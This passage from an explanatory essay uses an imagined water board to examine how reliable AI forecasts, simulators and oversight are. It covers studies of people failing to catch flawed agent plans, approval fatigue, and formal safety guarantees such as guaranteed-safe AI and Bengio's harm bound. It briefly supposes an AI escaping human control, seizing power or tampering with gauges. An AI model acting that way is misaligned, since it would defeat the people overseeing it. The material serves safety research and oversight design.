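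### Cost overruns and reference classes

Forecasts for large construction projects have a longer record. In 2002 the planning scholar Bent Flyvbjerg, with Mette Skamris Holm and Søren Buhl, compared the estimated and final costs of 258 transport projects. Nine out of ten cost more than the estimate. The average overrun was 45% for railways, 34% for bridges and tunnels and 20% for roads, and estimates had not become more accurate in 70 years. A 2014 study by Atif Ansar, Flyvbjerg and others covered 245 large dams, which are closer to the valley's weir, though much bigger. On average, they took 44% longer to build than planned and cost 96% more. A minority of dams with very large overruns pulled up the average cost overrun, and the median was 27%.

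These projects went over their estimates more often than under, so the difficulty of prediction alone doesn't explain the errors. Flyvbjerg blames optimism and promoters who deliberately give low figures to win approval. The optimizer's curse would add to the bias even if every estimator were honest, since governments tend to approve the projects that look cheapest. Critics such as Peter Love object that much of the increase in cost comes from changes made to the projects after approval. Such changes matter for deciding who is at fault, but a board paying for a project needs to allow for them too.

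Flyvbjerg's remedy, *reference-class forecasting*, builds on work by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. They found that people who plan a task think about its details and neglect how similar tasks have turned out. The method works like this:

1. Choose a group of finished projects similar to the proposed one.
2. Divide each project's actual cost by its estimated cost.
3. Decide how much risk of an overrun is acceptable, and raise the new estimate accordingly.

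Suppose the planner estimates that the valley's scheme will cost 12 million, and the board finds ten finished irrigation schemes whose ratios of actual to estimated cost are 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.4, 1.5, 1.7, 2.2 and 3.0. (All the valley's numbers in this section are illustrative.) Eight of the ten ratios are 1.7 or lower, so for roughly an 80% chance of staying within budget, the board should set aside 12 × 1.7 = 20.4 million. The average ratio is 1.53, which gives an expected cost of about 18.4 million. If the benefits are worth 18 million, the scheme is now expected to lose about 0.4 million, whereas the planner's estimate implied a gain of 6 million.

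In 2004 the British government adopted figures of this kind for transport projects. To have an 80% chance of staying within budget, planners had to add 57% to the estimate for a railway and 32% to the estimate for a road.

The board can make this correction without understanding why earlier schemes went over budget, so it works even when the planner knows far more than the board. But it covers only recorded quantities. If the files on the ten schemes list costs but not well levels, the board can't use them to forecast those levels. The board also has to choose the group, and a planner that wants approval could suggest one that makes its plan look good. If the planner has a long enough record, its own past forecasts would be the best group to use.

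### Reading an AI agent's plan

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) directly tested how well people check plans. In the study, 248 people carried out six everyday tasks with an AI agent, which wrote a plan and then followed it step by step in a simulation. Three of the plans were correct and three were flawed. About half of the participants read each plan without being able to edit it and said whether they trusted it to produce a correct outcome. One group of these participants could correct the agent's actions later and the other could not, so the table gives a range where the two groups' results differed.

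| Task | Plan | Users who rightly trusted or distrusted it | Correct results with no human involvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | flawed | 11–20% | 0% |
| Pay a credit card bill | flawed | 11–21% | 78% |
| Book a television repair | flawed | 3–10% | 44% |
| Set alarms | correct | 94–97% | 95% |
| Book flights | correct | 84–87% | 98% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | correct | 81% | 6% |

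People trusted most plans, whether correct or flawed. They trusted about 87% of each kind, so their trust did not indicate whether a plan was correct, and on average it was right half the time. If only one plan in ten had been flawed, the same people would have been right about 80% of the time but would still have caught only one flawed plan in eight.

Some of this trust was reasonable. He and colleagues counted any plan with a missing or wrong detail as flawed, and the credit card plan usually worked anyway. The currency plan was a clearer failure because it put two transactions into one step, although a tutorial had explained that the agent could carry out only one action per step. The plan never worked without editing, yet at least 80% of users trusted it.

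By contrast, the plan for the trip to Japan was correct, but the agent usually chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Nobody could have seen that by reading the plan. When users could correct each action as the agent proposed it, the success rate rose from 6% to 23%.

The other participants could edit the plans, but this helped only a little on the currency task, where success rose from zero to between 10% and 13%. On the alarm task, where the plan was already correct, some users introduced mistakes, and success fell from 95% to 75% when the agent then ran without supervision. The agent used GPT-3.5, a very old model by late 2026, so its own success rates are out of date. A better agent would make fewer mistakes, but those mistakes might be harder to spot.

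The water board could measure its tendency to approve schemes by reviewing some old ones whose results its members don't know. If it approves the failures as often as the successes, its approval of the new scheme is no evidence that the scheme will work.

### Approving actions as an agent works

Much human oversight of AI agents now happens while they work, when an agent asks for permission or hands over a result. Several studies from 2026 suggest why this oversight fails to stop some problems.

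*Confidence is a poor guide to correctness.* In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an agent whose output was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken and sometimes broken without causing an error message. The researchers recorded what people looked at, what they did and how confident they felt. People who missed the silent defects were often highly confident. Some had run general checks that could not have revealed the defect, and some had seen evidence of it and misread it. The board's engineer would make the first mistake if she relied on checking that the figures in the water budget added up, since they would add up whether or not the wells ran dry.

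The way an agent presents its work also affects how easily people can check it. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three studies of an agent that operates a computer. With the usual display, a long list of steps and summaries, people missed small errors that had large effects. A new design shortened the time they spent finding errors. But some difficulties came from the agent's built-in assumptions and from changes in people's idea of a correct answer as they went along, rather than from the display.

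When a person approves the same kind of request many times, the approvals become harder to interpret. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference. It recommends that tools show users which actions they can reverse and let them rule out a whole approach as well as a single action. A planner trained on a tired board's approvals would learn the wrong preferences.

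*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes oversight of individual actions as already under strain. It cites Anthropic measurements suggesting that experienced users let agents act without approval more often, but also interrupt them more often. This may be a sensible way to divide attention, but it depends on users seeing trouble in time to stop it. They can do this when an irrigation gate is flooding a field, but it is much harder when a well will take five years to run dry.

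### Language models against expert forecasters

The most closely watched comparison between human and AI foresight is ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs. It compares AI systems' forecasts of future events with those of *superforecasters*, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. A forecast's Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 80% for an event that occurs scores 0.04.

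The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* reported that superforecasters scored 0.017 better than the best language models, a lead of about a year of progress, and projected that models would catch up around November 2026. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were already statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The leading system, from Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models.

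The human results in this comparison date from 2024. The institute adjusts for differences in difficulty between old and new questions, but it accepts that the adjustment becomes less reliable with time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. *Not So Fast*, from Good Judgment, a company that works with superforecasters, objects that the AI systems are competing against human performance at a single point in time. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* estimated in July that the best professionals were still ahead, by about 36 points to 31 on a different scale, and expected parity in about six months.

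Another objection, more relevant to plans, is that forecasters are given the current market price on ForecastBench questions taken from prediction markets, where people bet on events. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that by August, 442 forecasters had scored worse than they would have by copying that price, and none had reliably beaten it. Cassi's system and the median superforecaster came closest. A good score on these questions therefore depends partly on information that other people have already gathered, which forecasters would not get from a market price for water levels in the valley's wells, because no market covers them.

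An AI forecaster could still help the board a good deal by estimating the chances of events that don't depend on the board's decision, such as a jump in cement prices, a government cut to farm subsidies or a dry summer next year.

### Forecasting the effect of a change

To predict the effect of a plan, a forecaster needs to compare the world with the plan to the world without it. This is hard because a small error in either forecast can cause a large error in the estimated effect. Suppose a valley will harvest 100,000 tonnes without the plan and 103,000 with it, and the planner predicts 100,000 and 106,000. Both forecasts are within 3% of the truth, but the predicted benefit is 6,000 tonnes, twice the actual 3,000.

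Social science offers some encouraging evidence. In 2024 Luke Hewitt, Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues used GPT-4 to simulate how Americans would respond in 70 survey experiments with 476 measured effects. The predicted effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the real ones, which was at least as good as human forecasters' predictions. A high correlation means that the model mostly got the effects' relative sizes right, but it could still have exaggerated them, since predictions that are all exactly twice the real size have a perfect correlation. The experiments measured how people answered questions after reading something, which, unlike a physical process such as seepage through gravel, is close to what a language model learns from text.

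In *CivWorldBench*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested predictions about a world where many parties react to one another. They used Freeciv, a strategy game in which civilisations trade, form alliances and fight, with a computer program playing every side. They saved the game, changed one thing, such as the money in a treasury or one civilisation's attitude to another, and ran it both with and without the change, which nobody can do with real events. They also made placebo changes that should have almost no effect.

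Eleven language models read reports on the game so far and predicted what would happen. For the size of an effect, the score is

1 − (sum of |predicted effect − real effect|) / (sum of |real effect|).

A perfect set of predictions scores 1, and predicting that nothing will change scores 0. Predicting twice the real effect also scores 0. In the harvest example, the predicted effect is 6,000 tonnes and the real effect is 3,000, so the score is 1 − 3,000/3,000 = 0. The table gives results for games in which the models had access to reports on every civilisation.

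| | Forecasts of quantities | Direction of effects | Size of effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning of a zero score | no better than extending the trend | no better than chance | no better than predicting no effect |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.37 | 0.16 | −0.25 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.33 | 0.33 | −0.08 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.27 | 0.28 | −0.60 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with a manual and tools | 0.37 | 0.58 | 0.13 |
| Estimated best possible | 0.68 | 0.92 | 0.39 |

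All eleven models beat the trend when forecasting quantities but did worse than predicting no effect when estimating the size of an effect. They mostly overreacted, and most changed their forecasts about as much for a placebo as for a real change. When a model got the direction right, between 17% and 35% of its estimates, depending on the model, were still more than twice the real effect. Stronger models have come out since, and Claude Opus 5's score suggests that the gap may be closing.

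GPT-5.6 Sol improved greatly and largely ignored the placebos when Li and colleagues gave it tools and a manual describing the game's rules and patterns from 447 other games. Much of its weakness therefore came from not knowing how this particular game worked. The board has no such manual for its valley and no large set of other valleys to learn from, though a planner with records from many irrigation schemes might have something similar.

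In a further experiment, four models advised an AI player, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, on its plans. One of the four was Qwen3.8-Flash-Next itself. Compared with letting the player review its own plan, advice from Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol raised its score by about 1.3 and 1.4 points. Advice from Kimi K3 lowered it by about 0.7, although Kimi K3 forecast quantities better than either. These averages come from only 36 games, but they are a reason not to choose an adviser by its rank on a forecasting leaderboard. Claude Opus 5 once saved two cities by pointing out that the player had mistaken a possible loss for a certain one. GPT-5.6 Sol once recommended higher taxes to pay for defences against an attack that never came.

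Language models predict the results of plans much better when they have all the rules. In *LLM-BabyBench*, Malek, Choukrani and colleagues (2025) described a small grid world completely in text and asked seven models where a robot would end up after a list of moves. Kimi-K2.5 was right 98% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 92%, and every model was far better at this than at writing its own plan. This fits the theory that checking a plan is easier than writing one when the checker has a correct model. Accuracy fell as the lists grew, to 77% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 5% for the weakest model on lists of 26 moves or more. An ordinary program would make no mistakes on this task, so where the rules are known, the board would do better to have a language model write or run such a program than to have it predict the result unaided.

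### Simulators that show failures as successes

Robot developers have started testing control programs in learned simulators before trying them on real machines. The simulator receives a picture of the scene and a sequence of movements, and generates a video of the predicted result. The board would be doing much the same thing if it judged the scheme by running it in the planner's model. *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of the field by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), warns that an inaccurate prediction can make an unsafe action look acceptable.

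Simulators often show an action succeeding when it failed in reality. For *WorldOracle*, Duan, Chen and colleagues (2026) recorded robots and human hands picking fruit, hanging towels, pouring water and opening drawers, and made sure about 40% of the attempts failed. They then gave seven simulators the starting picture and movements from each attempt. In one example, the real gripper closed on nothing, but the simulated one lifted the fruit.

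The best simulator on the main robot, GE-Sim 2.0, scored 73 out of 100 for putting the arm and objects in the right places over two-minute recordings. It scored 60 for the physical result, such as whether the cup was in the gripper. All the simulators got worse as the recordings went on. A viewer who saw the arm move exactly as instructed could reasonably trust a video that showed the wrong physical result.

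In *WorldFailBench*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) looked for the conditions under which a control program stops working. Using a conventional simulator as the standard, they found 60 pairs of similar scenes between which a program's success rate changed by at least 30 percentage points. They then ran the same programs on the same scenes in seven learned simulators, which understated the change in 400 of 420 comparisons (95%). In one pair, turning a bottle by a further 20 degrees cut a program's success rate from 100% to 0% in the conventional simulator. Four learned simulators predicted an improvement, one predicted no change, and two predicted a fall of 20 points.

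The 95% figure partly reflects how Zhang and colleagues chose the pairs. They looked for large changes, and no simulator can overstate a fall from 100% to 0%. But large changes are the ones that should prevent approval. The simulators also predicted failures at the wrong stages. When one program sorted blocks by size, 66% of its runs failed as it tried to grasp the small block. One learned simulator placed only 6% of failures at that stage and 46% later, when the robot puts a block down, so a developer who relied on it would have tried to fix the wrong part.

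One reason for these errors is that recordings of robots mostly show successes, so a simulator trained on them has few examples of what happens after a missed grasp. In *DreamTrue*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) reduced the problem without recording new failures. They altered the movements in existing recordings so that some would probably fail, and had their simulator generate the results. People had labelled thousands of generated videos for visible faults, such as an object that rises although the gripper missed it. The researchers trained a second model to recognise these faults and used its output to train the simulator. On 160 test cases, the share of videos with a faulty interaction fell from 48% to 6%.

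DreamTrue also estimated how often four control programs would succeed on simulated tasks. Its estimates were off by 7 percentage points on average, compared with 13 for the simulator it was tested against. An average error of 7 points is small enough to distinguish a program that works half the time from one that nearly always works.

The method removes faults that a person can see. GE-Sim 2.0 had visible interaction faults in only 7.5% of the same 160 cases. But when Duan and colleagues compared its videos with real recordings, using a different robot and different tasks, it got many physical results wrong. DreamTrue's developers acknowledge that when something blocks the camera's view, the training may even reward a video that looks natural but shows the wrong outcome. The sealed soil beneath the valley's moisture sensors would be a similar case, because the predicted readings would look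 normal.

The board can't correct for these errors with a single rule, because the language models in CivWorldBench mostly overstated the effects of a change, while the simulators in WorldFailBench nearly always understated them. Before the board relies on a model's forecasts, it needs to know which way that model errs, and it should test the model on schemes that went badly. A planner's model that correctly reproduces thirty successful schemes may simply predict success for any scheme.

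### Agents that have a simulator and use it badly

Even a perfect simulator helps only if its user chooses useful things to simulate. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of nine AI models that could try out an action in a simulator before taking it. The tasks included crossing a frozen lake, finding the way through a house and moving objects with a robot arm. The simulator was an exact copy of the environment, so its predictions were always right.

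Six of the nine models did worse on average with the simulator than without it. Llama 4 Maverick used it in nearly every task, and its success rate fell from 35% to 27%. GPT-5 used it in about a fifth of tasks, and its success rate rose from 47% to 48%. When Qian and colleagues required the models to simulate each action first, the results were even worse. Models that ran many simulations tended to fail more often, though this may be partly because they simulated more when a task was hard.

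The agents often planned again after each simulation without making progress. They also tended to simulate the action they already favoured and treat a plausible result as confirmation. Qian and colleagues suggest that an agent should instead simulate several alternatives and compare them. The models they tested are now old, and newer ones show signs of improvement. In CivWorldBench, GPT-5.6 Sol predicted the effects of changes better when it wrote and ran its own simulation of the game.

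People who commission simulations can also make the mistake of asking for only one forecast. If the board asks the planner to simulate only the proposed scheme, it will get a forecast that is probably good but learn little about what that forecast depends on. It would learn more by asking for forecasts with all the canals lined, half of them lined and none lined. If the predicted water level in the wells is the same in all three, the model probably has no link between canals and wells.

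## Guarantees that hold relative to a model

A proof that a plan is safe can cover every case the model allows, while a simulation covers only the cases somebody chooses to run. The proof can therefore include combinations of high rivers and jammed gates that nobody on the water board would think to try. It provides a *guarantee relative to a model*, meaning that the plan is safe if the world behaves as modeled. Some researchers want developers to provide such guarantees for powerful AI systems, and have proposed several ways to keep a guarantee useful when the model is partly wrong.

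### World model, specification and verifier

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, argue that testing alone cannot justify high confidence in a dangerous system, because testers may miss serious failures. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, for example, and users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. The paper proposes systems with three parts:

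- a world model in mathematical form
- a *safety specification*, which describes mathematically which effects are acceptable
- a *verifier*, which proves that the system meets the specification in the world model, or puts a limit on the probability that it does not.

For a policy π and a world model m, the specification gives a value ψ(π, m) between 0 and 1, such as the probability of a flood. The verifier calculates or estimates this value, and the system passes if the result is in a permitted range. A separate requirement links the model to the real world. The model must cover every future effect relevant to the specification and, where feasible, overestimate what could happen. The verifier cannot check this requirement because its calculation uses only the model.

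Dalrymple and colleagues grade world models by how much safety they would provide. A trained simulator that nobody can interpret is at Level 1, a model that experts have fully audited is at Level 3, and a model proved to be consistent with the laws of physics is at Level 4. Level 5 has no world model, because the guarantee must hold in every possible world. Such a guarantee could cover the commands that the valley's gate program sends but not flooding, since in some possible worlds the valley floods whatever the gates do.

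### A proof about flooding

Suppose the main canal runs past a village and has two gates in a row, either of which can keep the river out. The board will accept at most a 1% chance that the canal floods the village in the next 25 years. (All the valley's numbers in this section are illustrative.) The verifier might argue as follows:

| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| 1. Whenever the river gauge reads above two metres, the program orders both gates to shut. | The program's code |
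| 2. The canal floods the village only if the river rises above two metres and both gates stay open. | A model of the canal |
| 3. The river rises that high at most once a year, with a probability of at most 10% in any year. | River records |
| **4. When it does, each gate fails to shut with a probability of at most 2%, independently of the other.** | **Gate tests, and an assumption about the valley** |
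| 5. Both gates fail with a probability of at most 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004. | Arithmetic |
| 6. The chance of a flood is at most 0.1 × 0.0004 = 0.00004 in any year, and at most 25 × 0.00004 = 0.001 over 25 years. | Arithmetic |

The limit of 0.1% is well within what the board will accept. Steps 2 to 4 all depend on the valley, but the valley is most likely to depart from the model at step 4. The high water that makes the gates necessary also carries driftwood, which could jam both gates. If that happened in one flood out of ten, the chance of flooding the village over 25 years would be about 22%, even though the program would still follow its rule and the arithmetic would still be correct.

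To allow for errors in the model, Dalrymple and colleagues use the same arithmetic that bounded the growth of prediction errors. If a plan cannot fail in the model, it should succeed over n steps with a probability of at least (1 − ε)^n, where ε is the model's highest chance of being wrong at any step. Over 25 years, or 300 monthly steps, a model with a 0.1% chance of being wrong each month guarantees only a 74% chance of success. To keep the risk from model error below 1%, the board would need a model that is wrong in no more than about one month in 30,000, or once in 2,500 years, and the river's gauge records are too short to show that level of accuracy directly.

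### Proofs that need less from the model

One way to reduce the risk of error is to model only what matters to the specification. The flood proof leaves out crop yields and soil types without becoming weaker. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore don't need the complete world model that Jilk thought validation required. But someone still has to decide what is relevant, and they could mistakenly leave out something like the driftwood that jammed the gates.

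Another way is to overestimate what could happen, by replacing a detailed model with a coarse one that allows everything the detailed one does. The board could divide river levels into low, high and very high, and let the river jump from any level to any other within an hour. Real rivers rise more gradually, so this model includes many impossible histories. But if the village stays dry in every history the coarse model allows, it also stays dry in every history the detailed model allows.

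Dalrymple and colleagues recommend similar treatment for people, because they doubt that anyone can model human behaviour both accurately and intelligibly. The model lists what people might do without giving probabilities, and the verifier checks every possibility. For example, the model could let the farmers take any amount of water, from none to all that the canal can carry. If the canal never overflows in that model, it doesn't matter how farmers respond to the scheme. But the model also includes a day when all 300 farms refuse water at once, so the board might have to pay for a spillway it will never use.

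The board can also require a plan to be safe under every model in a set. This suits what economists call *Knightian uncertainty*, where nobody can attach reliable probabilities to the possibilities. Suppose the pumps in the wells keep working if the water falls by up to 200 centimetres, and each kilometre of lining lowers it by a fixed amount. The true amount is 5 centimetres, so lining all 40 kilometres would be just safe, but the board doesn't know this. The planner offers eight schemes, which line 5, 10, 15 and so on up to 40 kilometres. The board approves a scheme only if it is safe for every figure in a chosen range:

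| Range for the fall per kilometre (cm) | Board's confidence that the range includes the truth | Longest lining that passes (km) | Safe schemes rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 to 6 | 60% | 33 | 2 of 8 |
| 3 to 8 | 80% | 25 | 3 of 8 |
| 1 to 10 | 95% | 20 | 4 of 8 |
| 0 to 20 | 99% | 10 | 6 of 8 |

A wider range makes it more likely that the guarantee applies to the real valley, but it also rules out more schemes that would have been safe. The board can avoid this trade-off only by learning more. If test drilling showed with 99% confidence that the figure was between 4 and 6, the board could approve six of the schemes instead of two. But no range would help if the fall were not proportional to the length of the lining. Over limestone, for example, lining a single kilometre above the wrong cave might dry out a well.

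Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, proposes applying this reasoning to agents that keep learning. An existing method, *safe policy improvement*, keeps a set of models that fit the data and accepts a new policy only if it can be certified as an improvement under all of them. Delgrange acknowledges that the method needs a lot of data and does not scale to general environments. He suggests that agents also track how reliable their models are in different places. For example, a delivery robot trained mostly in a warehouse's main corridor might discover a shortcut. Its model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but only because the robot has never seen the forklifts that use it. A verifier that tracked the model's reliability would mark the route as uncertified. The paper proposes a research agenda and does not test a complete system.

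### A bound based on cautious hypotheses

When a plan must be safe under every model in a set, a far-fetched model can rule it out as easily as a likely one. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes taking account of how plausible each model is. The paper describes a committee whose members hold different theories, one of which is correct. A majority vote could overrule the member who is right about a danger. Following the most pessimistic member would be safe, but that member may hold a theory that the evidence has made very unlikely.

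Suppose the board has four hypotheses about the wells, with these probabilities after it has studied the available data:

| Hypothesis | Probability | Chance that the scheme dries out the wells |
|---|---|---|
| A. The river feeds the wells | 70% | 1% |
| B. The canals supply some of the water | 25% | 30% |
| C. The canals supply most of it | 4% | 90% |
| D. The canals supply all of it, through limestone caves | 1% | 100% |

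The probability-weighted average chance of harm is about 13%, which would be a serious underestimate if C or D were true. Bengio and colleagues instead keep a shortlist of plausible hypotheses and use the most pessimistic one. They rank the hypotheses from most to least probable and keep each one whose probability is at least α times the combined probability of itself and those above it. If α is 0.1, only A and B stay on the list, and the estimated chance of harm is 30%. If α is 0.02, C stays too, and the estimate is 90%. If α is 0.004, all four stay, and the estimate is 100%.

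Their main result is that, if α is small enough, then with a probability of at least 1 − δ,

chance of harm under the true hypothesis ≤ highest chance of harm under any hypothesis on the shortlist,

and this holds at every point in time, however much data has arrived. "Small enough" means that α is less than δ times the true hypothesis's *prior*, its probability before any data. The argument goes like this:

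1. As data arrive, the probability of the true hypothesis may go up or down, but 1 divided by that probability does not grow on average.
2. If a positive quantity does not grow on average, the chance that it ever reaches 1/δ times its starting value is at most δ.
3. So, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, the probability of the true hypothesis never falls below δ times its prior.
4. That is more than α, which is enough to keep the true hypothesis on the shortlist.
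5. The most pessimistic hypothesis on the shortlist therefore predicts at least as much harm as the true one.

This guarantee requires the board to be cautious. If the true hypothesis had a prior of 10% and the board wanted 95% confidence, α would have to be below 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005. All four hypotheses would then stay on the list, and the board would have to reject the scheme even if A were true.

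A simpler rule applies when the data are independent samples from an unchanging source. Given enough data, the hypothesis with the highest product of probability and predicted harm gives a valid upper limit. In the table this is B, so the limit would be 30%. But Bengio and colleagues do not calculate how much data is enough, and they consider the assumption of independent samples unrealistic. In the valley, lining the canals would change the source of the data.

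Both results assume *realizability*, meaning that the true hypothesis has a prior above zero. If the board had listed only A and B, the estimate could never exceed 30%, even if canal water was draining through caves to the wells. Bengio and colleagues hope that later work can replace complete theories of the world with partial ones, like the cautious stories people tell about what might go wrong.

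Data may also fail to separate a true hypothesis from a false one. Suppose one hypothesis predicts when the wells will be dry, and another predicts when the gauges will record them as dry. The two make the same predictions while the gauges work, so no amount of data from that period can favour either. With a small enough α, both are very likely to stay on the shortlist. If tampering with the gauges is harmful under the first hypothesis, a cautious system could avoid tampering even before any data separated the two.

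Bengio and colleagues tested the bound in a simple game. An agent chose among ten actions up to 25 times, learning from the rewards how good each action was. Any reward above a certain limit caused an explosion that ended the game, and a guardrail blocked actions that looked too dangerous. Over 10,000 games, a guardrail with a very small α blocked almost everything, so the agent rarely caused an explosion but earned little reward. With α close to 1, the guardrail blocked few actions and explosions were frequent. With values of α in between, it did about as well as a guardrail that averaged over the hypotheses. The game gives little reason to prefer the more complicated method in practice, although only that method comes with a proof.

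### The Scientist AI proposal

The bound could become part of *Scientist AI*, a system that Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. It would explain and predict events but not pursue goals. One component generates theories to explain the data, and another uses those theories to answer questions. Both keep track of their uncertainty. Scientist AI could serve as a guardrail for AI agents by estimating the probability of harm before an agent acts and blocking the action if the estimate is too high. The cautious shortlist is one way to make that estimate.

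Such a system could give the water board a forecast without having learned to seek the board's approval. But like a second critic trained on the same data, it would add little if it also lacked evidence that canal water reaches the wells.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, ask whether training could accidentally produce a predictor with goals of its own. Their design separates facts from statements that people make. If a contractor's brochure promises that the wells will stay full, the training data record that the brochure makes this promise, and the system has to estimate separately whether it is true. Training also never rewards the predictor for what happens after people use its predictions. The paper's main theorem is

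probability that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

R is the highest share of dangerous predictors in any group when untrained predictors are grouped by how far their answers are from the ideal ones. C is the most that training can multiply the share in a group. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability that the trained predictor is dangerous would be at most one in a million. Nobody can calculate either number directly, but Bengio and colleagues argue that R should be tiny because a major harm, such as an AI system's escape from human control, would require many coordinated false reassurances. In their example, a harm requires 10,000 errors, each with a probability of 1%. If the errors were independent, the probability of all of them would be 10^−20,000.

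A missing link in a world model is different, because it can cause thousands of false reassurances at once without any coordination. The theorem doesn't cover this. Bengio and colleagues exclude harm from honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, and they measure danger by the probabilities an ideal reasoner would reach from the same data, rather than by what is true. They say that whether those probabilities would reflect the relevant hazards is a separate question. A predictor could satisfy the theorem and still be wrong about the wells.

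They also point out that many small risks, each acceptable alone, can add up. If the board approved 300 minor changes to the canals and each raised the odds of dry wells by 1%, the odds would end up about 20 times as high. Limiting the risk of each decision is not enough unless somebody also keeps track of the total.

### The dispute over formal guarantees

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) argues that advocates of formal guarantees overlook limits that engineers have understood for decades. Like Jilk, Dickson points out that physics, chemistry and biology lack complete rules. Even with such rules, a verifier would need accurate data about the world's starting state, which are very hard to get, as Oreskes and colleagues explained for groundwater.

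Dalrymple and colleagues had already answered the objection that the world is too complex to model, partly by arguing that a model can include uncertainty about itself, so a poor model will produce a weak guarantee rather than a false one. This works for uncertainties the modeller knows about, such as how far the wells will fall, but not for things nobody considered, such as the driftwood.

Another answer is that an AI system could threaten humanity only if it could reliably carry out complicated plans, which would mean that sufficiently accurate models are possible. This argument is reasonable for an AI system that deliberately seizes power, but weaker for accidents, because a planner can dry out a well without an accurate model of groundwater. Even if the planner contained an accurate model, its overseers might be unable to extract or understand it.

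Their last answer is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This seems right, and it is an advantage over a general feeling that the scheme is sound. Anyone who reads step 4 of the flood proof can ask whether the gates fail independently. The advantage disappears if people remember the 0.1% without the assumptions it depends on.

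Some commenters on Dickson's essay looked for common ground. One agreed with most of its specific points but expected formal methods to matter more as AI systems became better at mathematics and attackers became more powerful. The computer-checked proofs that AI systems produced in October 2026 support the first part of that prediction. AI systems make proofs easier to produce, but they do not supply data about physical materials such as gravel. Another commenter described a compromise from chip design, where engineers prove that small parts are correct and test the whole design with random inputs. Verifying even one such part, a circuit for dividing numbers, took 7.5 hours of computing.

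In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) likes formal verification and favours a mix of approaches, but thinks that many papers substantially overclaim. At the other end of the debate is the physicist Max Tegmark, a co-author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, he suggests that it should be illegal to build artificial general intelligence without quantitative safety limits, just as it is illegal to sell drugs without them. The comparison partly supports the critics' case, because regulators learn how safe a drug is mainly from trials on people rather than from proofs about a model of the body.

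How good a world model needs to be depends on what is being guaranteed. Dalrymple and colleagues list machines for making DNA that "provably cannot synthesize certain pathogens" among the easier early projects. If "certain pathogens" means a fixed list of sequences, the proof is about a program that compares strings of letters. They also describe a more ambitious version that would reject any sequence that could help someone make a pathogen. That version needs a model of how molecules cause disease, so Dickson's objections apply to it in full.

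### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The largest test of these ideas in this section is a programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public research funder. David Dalrymple, lead author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, was the programme's first director. The original plan, published in early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a "gatekeeper", a system that checks the AI's outputs against a specification.

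In November 2025 the programme changed direction. Dalrymple explains in the ARIA interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that the programme had been about to choose a team to develop specialised AI for producing guarantees. He expected to reject every applicant, because general AI models had improved faster than he had predicted and would probably soon have many of the necessary skills. ARIA cancelled the selection shortly before applications closed. The programme would instead expand its tools for writing and checking proofs, which any AI system could use. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect power grids, water systems and other infrastructure from cyberattacks.

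The second version of the programme's thesis, from May 2026, confirms the change. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann, who now directs the programme, reports that it moved £18 million from specialised AI to the tools. She also thinks timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient. AI agents can write software much faster than people can check it, and the new goal is to close that gap with AI-assisted modelling and proof.

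The programme runs until the end of 2027. Its tools will be open source by default, and the first applications will be in cybersecurity. Ammann cites earlier American work in which verified software, including software on a helicopter, withstood sustained attacks by testers. Later applications could include energy, transport and medical devices. She suggests that for scientific models, such as those of climate or epidemics, the aim may have to shift from proving a model correct to checking that it is consistent.

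Neither document says that guarantees about the physical world have failed. Dalrymple starts with software because results come faster and cyberattacks are an urgent threat. But Dickson's objections are also weakest for software, because the rules a program follows are known exactly.

Ammann expects that as proofs become easier to produce, trust will depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions behind them, which people will need to audit carefully. She lists water operations among the possible applications. An AI system might then easily prove steps 1, 5 and 6 of the flood argument, leaving the board's engineer more time to find out what driftwood does to the gates.

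## Ways of acting that need less prediction

If driftwood can jam both gates at once, the proof about flooding no longer protects the village. The board can keep looking for gaps like this in its model, or it can work in a way that depends on fewer predictions. It could build the scheme in stages and stop when a forecast fails, have the planner choose among ordinary schemes, limit how much a scheme may change, or use a planner whose training rewarded only steps that people approved in advance. Each method spares the board some forecasts but still depends on others. (All the valley's numbers in this section are illustrative.)

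### Stopping when a prediction fails

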